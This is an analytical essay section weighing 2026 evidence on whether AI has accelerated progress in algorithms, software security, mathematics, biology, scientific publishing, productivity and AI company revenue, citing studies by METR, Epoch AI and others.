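A new AI method can also speed up progress without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This looks like one method overtaking another, as in Kurzweil's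 chain of S-curves. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, before AI assistance became the main cause.

There are some signs of a loop. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though its researchers changed their minds about this several times as they learned more. Mowshowitz also lists rising estimates of Anthropic's speed-up, from at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and then METR's 1.9. A growing speed-up would produce this rise, but so would adding more data from unreleased models to the same calculation. METR's interval also includes all three numbers.

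A self-sustaining loop would also need software to become more efficient at a rising rate, and the public record does not show this. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running measures of better algorithms up to August and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and the only change for which a language model is credited made it 0.6% faster. In a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but AI is credited in only five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the total improvement.

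METR finds this puzzling, because in January researchers reported that a simple and very cheap AI system had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. But METR also quotes Jerry Tworek's observation that people had used a great deal of AI in the small-model competition without much result. Companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. Many of the gains also have only a small effect on the whole process. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one frequent calculation in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by only 1%.

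### Discoveries in other fields

The same METR study looked for a change of pace in other kinds of discovery, using January 2026 as the likely turning point. The clearest case is security flaws in software:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in all of 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a program for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
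| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

The totals overstate the importance of these discoveries, but not all of them are trivial. In cURL, the number of flaws above the lowest severity rose from 2 to 14. Only three of those 14 show any sign that AI found them, although AI may have helped with others. By one count, disclosures rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose only 10%. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, but the pattern resembles Rescher's law, under which routine findings multiply faster than important ones.

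Some of the rise may reflect more spending rather than higher productivity. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of AI use to people looking for flaws. Existing software also contains a limited number of flaws, so a rapid search could use them up, like the fish in Thorstad's pond, unless programmers add new ones as quickly.

METR judged in August that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated somewhat, but that the evidence was weak. It used lists of open problems that mathematicians had compiled in advance, which avoids the bias of choosing important results with hindsight. Mathematicians solved 13 of the roughly 100 problems on one list, by Ben Green, between 2019 and 2025. In the first eight months after Green's latest revision, people and AI systems settled two more and half of another. At the old rate, three or more solutions in eight months would occur by chance about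 one time in eight, so this list alone is weak evidence of acceleration.

The individual results are more striking. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a system of polynomials changes volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another system of polynomials can reverse it. In 2026 Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. OpenAI's Astra constructed the first non-sofic group, a collection of symmetries that no sequence of rearrangements of finite sets can approximate well.

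Larger results followed METR's count. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. People had solved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a table of numbers, a close relative of the determinant, is not bounded by any polynomial in the table's size. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month. METR's cautious verdict on mathematics is therefore out of date. A few famous problems are still too few to measure a growth rate, but the earlier record has nothing close to several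 solutions of this difficulty in two months.

Laboratory science has changed less. In November, OpenAI reported tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, and about 11% of the proteins tested bound to their targets. The result shows that a general-purpose model can contribute to work outside computing. How much sooner anyone will have a useful drug is still unclear, because a protein that binds to its target must still go through a long process of laboratory tests and clinical trials.

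### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners objected to the race to solve famous problems. They accepted that AI can now solve major ones, but argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that a solution is only a proxy for it.

Counting solved problems was a fair way to measure the growth of knowledge while people had to develop new theory to solve them, because others could then use that theory elsewhere. If machines solve problems in ways that explain nothing, the count can rise much faster than the number of usable ideas. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician whom METR quotes, predicted in August that AI would settle 99% of current questions by the end of 2026 and that people would understand few of the answers.

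How much is lost when people don't understand a result depends on the result. A counterexample is useful even if no one can see why it exists, because it saves people from trying to prove something false. Programs can also build on a formally checked proof without anyone understanding it. Knowledge may therefore be able to keep growing without human understanding, but people would find the growth much harder to predict. Several of the definitions that Sandberg collected equate a technological singularity with a loss of predictability.

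AI has increased the output of papers more clearly than the output of ideas. Combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined the content of papers and abstracts on the same server as well as their number. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI, where titles and abstracts had also become more alike since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and the theorems did not contain fewer errors. Output per author had risen, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

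Brand suggests that the largest effect of language models on open academic science so far may be more research about language models. That was a reasonable reading in June, but it covers only published research, and counting figures and theorems doesn't show whether they have improved. A separate concern is that AI papers are growing more similar. When many researchers pursue the same ideas, they duplicate one another's work, which lowers λ in Jones's equation. Copies of one AI model could have the same effect.

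### Output and productivity

National statistics show little of this yet. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicators for productivity and output growth were both neutral, as they would be in the early years of a real acceleration.

Suppose that the flow of useful ideas doubled at the start of 2026, that total factor productivity (TFP) had been growing by 0.8% a year, and that each year companies adopt a tenth of the ideas they have not yet used. The extra ideas would add less than 0.1 percentage points to yearly TFP growth after one year, about 0.2 after three and 0.5 after ten. Yearly TFP growth often moves by more than a full point for reasons unrelated to technology, so economists would need years of data to notice the change.

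Earlier technologies took even longer. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up about eight years later, then faded within roughly a decade. Even a clear rise in the figures may therefore be temporary.

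AI could spread faster, since a company can start using a new model on the day of its release. However, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Pethokoukis, 2026) argues that a new record for how long models can work without help will not by itself persuade American companies to let them do so. It seems reasonable to expect a lag of at least several years between faster research and visibly faster productivity growth, and probably a longer one for drugs and power plants than for software.

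AI companies' revenue responds much sooner. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow 8-fold in 2026. More revenue also pays for more chips, a version of the loop from wealth to research. But the combined growth rate can rise even if no company's own rate does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's increasing share of the total would raise the combined rate.

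An example with two hypothetical companies shows how strong this effect is. One starts with 95% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other starts with 5% and grows tenfold every year. Although neither company's growth rate changes, their combined revenue grows 3.8-fold in the first year, 4.3-fold in the second, 5.5-fold in the third and 7.1-fold in the fourth. Hanson's account of economic history describes the same process on a larger scale, with a faster mode of growth gradually taking over the total. The combined growth rate can never exceed that of the faster company, so the test is whether Anthropic, or a successor, begins to grow more than tenfold a year.

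### Whether present AI methods are enough

Some researchers accept that machines could make knowledge growth speed up again but doubt that today's kind of AI can. Developers mainly build this kind of AI by training a large neural network to predict human writing and other data, then improving it through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The critics disagree about what it lacks.

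Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that language models mainly imitate people and do not learn from their own experience as they work. Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and leading models need many trillions of words, while a child needs well under a billion. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world behaves.

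These objections were easier to defend in April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised most of the world's facts without, as far as he knew, making a discovery. The models have since made many, and one possible explanation, from METR, is that developers moved from training them on human writing to training them directly on whether an attempt works. If so, the critics had a point about the older method, and part of the remedy was a step towards what Sutton recommended, although the systems still do most of this learning before release.

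Without continual learning, which means learning during ordinary use, the feedback loop would be slower but would not necessarily stop. An agent that discovers a better technique can write it down for other agents to read, but building the lesson into the underlying model requires further training, which takes weeks or months. Continual learning would shorten the generation time of this part of the loop. By Ord's argument, a long generation time limits how fast growth can become but does not prevent growth.

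Poor sample efficiency is a serious handicap where examples are rare, as with uncommon diseases or untested materials. It has mattered less in mathematics and programming, because a computer can produce and check practice problems in almost unlimited numbers. AI research shares some of this advantage, since every training run produces scores. But tests that need a full-size model remain expensive, and a system that learned more from each test would need fewer.

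Ord has pointed to another weakness of reinforcement learning, which is that it provides less information per hour of work as tasks get longer. A pass-or-fail grade contains at most one bit of information, however long the attempt took. When tasks grow from ten minutes to ten hours, a system that works for the same total time receives only a sixtieth as many grades. Developers can partly avoid this problem by grading intermediate steps, and the time horizon of AI systems has so far kept rising. The problem would be greatest in training the judgement that Anthropic finds lacking in Claude, because it may take years to learn whether a research goal was worth choosing.

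Many fields also have no automatic way to score results. METR observes that scientists mostly judge one another's work by its quality, and that fields with a single numerical measure are generally those where results are easy to check. Easy checking helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and in finding software flaws. It can't be the whole explanation, because improvements to algorithms are just as easy to check and the public record of them shows no acceleration. METR's other possible explanations include how much money people spend on each kind of search, how hard the problems are for AI, and how much companies keep secret.

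On the 2026 evidence, present methods can produce discoveries of the highest difficulty where a computer can check the answer, so it is hard to argue that AI software cannot improve much further without a new AI method. The case for a new method is stronger in fields where answers have to be tested by physical experiment. OpenAI, for example, needed laboratory tests to find out which of its protein designs worked. A system that learned more from each test, as Chollet wants, or that could predict the results from a good model of the physical world, as LeCun wants, would speed up such fields far more than one that only produced more designs.
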